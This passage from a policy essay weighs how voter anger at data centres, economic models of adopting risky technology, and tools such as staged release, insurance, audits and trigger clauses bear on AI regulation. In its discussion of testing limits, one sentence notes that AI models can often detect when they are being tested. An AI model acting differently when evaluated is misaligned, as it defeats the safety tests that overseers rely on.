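Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that opposition to data centres gave Democrats an advantage. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to an unexpected Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. When Newsweek published its analysis, 15 House Republicans had lost, and it rated 13 of them as strong supporters of AI. That figure means little without the share of strong supporters among Republicans who kept their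 seats. Republicans in Congress were also much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, so a general swing against Republicans would have removed many supporters of AI even if no voter had thought about the issue.

AI could still have tipped a few close races, but the evidence is too weak to show that it decided most of them. One election in an unusually good year for Democrats also cannot show whether voters would punish support for AI in other circumstances.

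Legislators' beliefs about an election may matter more than what actually happened. Melnick found that Ralph Nader's label on a vote could by itself worry legislators. Politicians who think "Data Center Darline" lost because of her nickname may avoid the industry's money, whether or not they are right. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that, after the election, Senator Markey predicted technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

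### From electricity bills to model safety

Anger about data centres may not lead to rules on model safety, because there are easier ways to satisfy it. A state could make data centres pay the full cost of their power, or a company could build elsewhere. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to stop its data centres from raising other customers' bills. If companies kept such promises, some of their opponents might lose interest, just as German politicians came under less pressure once the solar surcharge stopped rising.

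Suppose 60,000 voters in a district use AI and 3,000 live near a proposed data centre. If 1 per cent of the users would change their vote to get it built, and 30 per cent of the neighbours would change theirs to stop it, a legislator who blocks it loses 600 votes and gains 900. If she votes for compulsory model testing instead, the neighbours have no particular reason to reward her. Their opposition to AI companies helps a safety rule only if somebody persuades them that the rule and the data centre are connected.

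General discontent is also hard to turn into a safety rule. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that voters felt they were losing control, rather than being angry about "any one very specific thing happening with AI". In Cygnal's poll, voters named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Legislators could respond with hearings, higher taxes or age limits, without requiring anyone to test a model.

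Opposition may also weaken as more people come to rely on AI. Parents who want it out of schools may use it at work, and a town that fought a data centre may come to depend on its property taxes. But some losses will grow at the same time. Workers who lose their jobs to AI do not gain a deployer's interest in protecting it, and each new data centre affects more people living nearby. Nobody has followed the same communities long enough to tell which change will be faster.

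### Which losses have political force

Losses from AI are most likely to outweigh its benefits politically when they fall on people who can organise or who vote in the same place. A data centre's neighbours vote in the same local elections, while the people who benefit from it are scattered across the world. Job losses spread over thousands of employers are harder to organise around, unless they fall on a profession with a strong union. Catastrophic risk falls on everyone, so by Olson's logic few people will do much about it, and action will depend largely on wealthy donors and committed campaigners.

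To turn against AI, people must also notice a loss and know whom to blame. Households see their electricity bill every month, but part of any increase may come from old power lines or fuel prices. Workers know when they have been made redundant, but their employer may not mention AI. People don't see the main benefit of a safety test, the accidents it prevents.

The losses must also be ones that a single rule can remedy. Banning a data centre gives its neighbours most of what they want, but no single law would satisfy artists, parents and people who fear extinction. A broad coalition can try to combine their demands, as environmental and consumer groups did when they negotiated with the pesticide industry in the 1980s. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on building data centres, arguing that AI threatened jobs and that democracy needed time to catch up. The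 pause would please many neighbours and might slow the training of more powerful models, but it would leave existing models untested.

A visible disaster can turn a campaign against high prices into a safety law. Senator Estes Kefauver began trying to reform the American drug industry in 1959 with hearings on high prices, and by 1962 his bill was at risk of failing. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely abroad, had caused severe birth defects. Congress dropped most of the measures on prices and passed a law that strengthened safety controls and required manufacturers to prove their drugs were effective.

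## Whether to regulate early, and how to keep later rules possible

A government can have good reason to regulate AI early even if it isn't sure that AI will cause a disaster. Some early measures work like a financial option, in that the government accepts a small burden now so that it can act later if it needs to. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it will one day need to limit AI, and that the limit would then be worth 100. If waiting would make the limit impossible, keeping it possible is worth 20 today, so a measure that does this with a burden of 5 is worthwhile. But if the government would still have a 90 per cent chance of passing the limit after waiting, the measure is worth only 2, which is less than its burden. The case for acting early therefore depends on how much harder it would be to pass rules later.

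### The case for acting early

Barnett sets out what governments would need to enforce a demanding restraint, a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would have to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and check one another's compliance. The plan focuses on training because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

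For now, Barnett recommends only groundwork, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and making developers report what their models can do. He expects this to cost fairly little. This groundwork would help much less with rules that rely on lawsuits or on companies reporting their own test results, so his argument is weaker for those rules.

Barnett rates five of his fifteen developments as almost impossible to reverse, six (including society's dependence on AI) as difficult, and four (including company influence) as reversible. These ratings are his judgements, and he gives no measurements or scoring method. He also says that dependence and company influence make each other worse. If he is right, a government that curbed the companies' lobbying might see their influence return while people still relied on their products.

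The experts whom Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 also thought that early opportunities can disappear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet as its example. The internet's designers wrote the basic protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Officials prosecuted him but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and businesses then built on the same protocols.

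The internet's history is better evidence of technical lock-in than of the constituency argument, because it does not depend on users or companies blocking a security rule. Ignorance was not the main problem either, since researchers had been warning about computer security since the 1970s and policymakers still dealt with incidents one at a time. Bommasani and colleagues favour early measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure, outside testing and a system for reporting accidents, but they take no position on any particular bill.

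### The case for waiting

Early rules can be aimed at the wrong thing. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. SB 1047 would have identified dangerous models partly by how much they cost to train. Bommasani and colleagues report that within months of the veto, developers were making much of their progress by letting models compute for longer while answering, and building a model of a given ability took less computing power than before. A rule based on training costs could have missed some capable models.

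Delaying AI adoption also deprives people of its benefits. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. Even the prospect of stricter law can discourage invention. Gans cites research which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after courts seemed likely to extend manufacturers' liability.

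Some harms may become apparent only once people use a product. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples that are hard to assess before a product reaches the market. A laboratory can check whether a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, but it cannot easily reproduce a year of daily conversations between the chatbot and the child.

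An early rule can also give some companies a reason to defend it. Suppose compliance costs each developer $10 million a year. That is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The large company may come to support the rule because it keeps competitors out, and may then resist replacing it with a better one. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdensome requirements that unfairly favour established companies. The risk is greatest for licensing and expensive audits, and small for a duty to report accidents.

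### Two models of adopting a risky technology

Economists have used formal models to study how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should usually be slow, while Gans concludes that it should often be faster. They disagree mainly because they assume different things about how people discover harm.

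In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A hypothetical planner who wants the best result for society does not know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more confident that none is with each year that passes without one.

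The planner adopts the technology in a sector once the extra output it brings now exceeds μ × λ × η × L. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the kind that leads to a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is everything the sector would lose by being stuck. In the main example, μ, λ and η start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, which multiply to 0.5 per cent a year. But for the most dangerous sectors L is about 336 times a year's output, so the expected loss from adopting at the start is about 1.7 years' output for every year of use.

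Twenty years without a disaster reduce μ from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and forty reduce it to about 3 per cent. The planner therefore adopts the technology in the safest sectors first and takes about 40 years to reach the last. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, adoption takes almost 60 years, because a faster-improving technology would do more damage if it proved harmful, and a short delay would sacrifice only a small part of its long-run benefits. Faster improvement slows adoption only when the potential damage is larger than the benefits.

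This caution depends on some sectors being unable to switch back. If every sector could, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning. But the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles in September 2026 show that schools can reverse at least part of such a decision.

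In this model, learning comes with time, no matter how few people use the technology. In Gans's main model, it comes from use, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests can reveal the harm without any use.

The table applies Gans's set-up to a hypothetical technology over two years, which count equally. Full use brings benefits of 10 a year and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 44 a year. Laboratory tests always detect any harm by the end of the first year. The last two columns show how many potential users should adopt the technology in the first year.

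| How people discover harm | Can they stop using it? | 20% chance of harm | 25% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot | Either | Everyone | Nobody |
| Through use | Yes | Everyone | Everyone |
| Through use | No | 59% | 44% |
| Through laboratory tests | Yes | Everyone | Nobody |
| Through laboratory tests | No | Nobody | Nobody |

Full use of a new technology can be worthwhile even if the expected damage in the first year exceeds the benefit, provided people learn through use and can stop. For example, a technology might have a 25 per cent chance of being harmful, with a year of full use bringing a benefit of 10 and expected damage of 11. There is a 75 per cent chance that it proves safe and brings another 10 in the second year, and otherwise everyone gives it up. If people cannot stop, a smaller trial is better. If tests can find the harm, nobody needs to take the first-year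 risk.

Whether Acemoglu and Lensman's model or Gans's fits AI better depends on the harm. Developers can test whether an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon before releasing it to the public, and Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Withdrawing the AI model after an attack would also not undo the harm to victims. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution therefore suits such dangers better. Gans's argument is stronger for effects on schooling or work, which depend on how people behave over time. Even for dangerous abilities, testing has limits, because AI models can often detect that they are being tested.

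Neither model includes politics. Both treat the chance of being stuck as fixed, whereas the constituency argument implies that it rises as more people adopt the technology. That weakens Gans's case for rapid adoption, since the use that reveals a harm would also make the harm harder to remove. The argument doesn't justify a complete halt, though, because people can learn from a small trial while it is still easy to stop.

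### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a new technology's effects, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. In a passage quoted by Croy, he defined these as decisions whose mistakes people can discover "quickly and cheaply" and whose harm is small and easy to undo.

Genus and Stirling describe practical advice that includes keeping several technologies available, building in small units and avoiding large fixed costs. Collingridge regarded long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. Data centres have all of these. He also described how suppliers expand because they expect demand to grow, and customers then adjust to the extra supply, which seems to confirm the forecast. Something similar could happen if companies built data centres for expected AI use and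 then promoted new uses to fill them.

A developer that keeps an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies. A government that followed Collingridge would therefore worry more about a developer publishing a powerful model's weights than about it offering the same model through an app. The government could also fund different approaches to building AI, as Gans proposes, so that regulators had an alternative if the dominant one proved unsafe. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system for a while, which would slow the growth in switching costs that the second premise describes.

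Flexibility costs money, and Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust, because nobody knew that exhaust would matter. If people cannot predict harms, they cannot tell whether extra flexibility is worth the money. Croy more modestly proposes making sure that at least some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct.

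Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error needed groups that share power, each with a veto. Vetoes can prevent a reckless decision, but they would also let an AI industry block the correction of a mistake.

### Reducing what people would lose

The first two premises of the constituency argument are that deployment gives people a stake in AI and that this stake grows. Releasing a model in stages limits both the stake and its growth while evidence comes in. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox in which low-risk sectors can adopt freely while high-risk ones wait. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for supervised trials of individual systems, and Eguiluz and colleagues note that the authorities can suspend or end a trial that endangers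 health, safety or rights.

A small release can miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing a single case. Competitors can also release first, as two graduates did when they published their own version of the full GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original. According to a guest article in Business & Finance, more than 1,000 people, including Acemoglu, signed a 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models for at least six months, but there was no sign that the laboratories had done so. Staged release is therefore more likely to last if the law requires it of everyone.

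Limits on new models can spare existing users, as Britain's generational tobacco ban does, but New Zealand repealed a similar law, so this does not guarantee that a rule will last. Regulators would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, and each reduction could start a new political fight. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match a prohibited model two years later with a ninth of the computing power.

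People can adapt more easily if they get notice and the old and new models overlap for a while. Naito recommends both, along with gradual rollouts. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits this advice. Only the withdrawal it announced in advance lasted, though other things had also changed by then. Naito's proposals are untested, and he acknowledges that keeping an old model running also keeps its flaws in use. Notice also gives opponents time to organise, and a regulator facing an immediate danger could not give it.

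Compensation replaces some of what people lose. The tobacco buyout broke up the growers as a political group, but it also removed their reason to bargain over regulation. Germany's 2020 law on ending coal power promised €4.35 billion to lignite plant operators, and critics argued that some of the plants would have become unprofitable anyway. AI deployers could exaggerate their losses in the same way. Promising compensation too early might also increase dependence on AI, because a business that expects payment if its system is banned has less reason to keep an alternative. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by offering payment only in the law that imposes the restriction, and only for costs that a business could not reasonably have avoided.

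### Giving safety rules their own defenders

The third premise is that opponents of a rule organise better than the people it protects. Lawmakers can change that balance by giving an organised group a reason to want the rule. Insurers, for example, have supported car safety rules because fewer injuries mean fewer claims. When the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm went to court, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the government had not justified its decision.

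Governments could require AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause, which would give insurers a reason to demand testing. But an insurer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $20 billion or $2 trillion, so it has too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

Compulsory audits would create another group with an interest in testing. Gans discusses a more ambitious proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set the required results, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would judge the regulators by their results. Gans notes the risk of capture, and a company could choose the most lenient regulator. Having the government assign auditors and pay them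 from a levy on developers would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but auditors would still have an interest in more auditing, whether or not it makes models safer.

### Deciding in advance

The fourth premise is that lawmakers give way to opposition or avoid provoking it. A trigger clause is meant to avoid this problem by settling the response beforehand. For example, a law might bar developers from releasing any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability until they have added specified safeguards. Lawmakers would vote before anyone depended on the model, and opponents would later have to change an existing law rather than block a new one.

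AI companies have written similar triggers into their own safety policies. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and a trigger in law would be harder to draft. Barnett warns that nobody can yet identify clear points of no return, so a threshold could easily be too low to be tolerable or too high to be useful.

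Organised groups can also defeat an automatic rule. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would cut Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Congress let one cut take effect in 2002, then blocked later ones 17 times before abolishing the formula in 2015. A rule that automatically withdrew AI from hospitals or schools could be blocked in the same way, but fewer people would oppose one that stopped a new model from launching.

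A less ambitious option is a review clause, which requires lawmakers or regulators to reconsider a rule on a set date. Early rules are risky because so little is known when they are written, and a review lets lawmakers or regulators correct them as they learn more. American law requires the EPA to review every pesticide every 15 years. The agency was due to finish its first full round in October 2022, but Congress gave it four more years. For AI, a 15-year cycle would be far too slow even if every review finished on time. A shorter cycle would need enough staff, and lawmakers would have to decide what happens if a review is late. Letting the rule expire would give its opponents a reason to delay the review, while keeping it in force would give them a reason to want the review finished.
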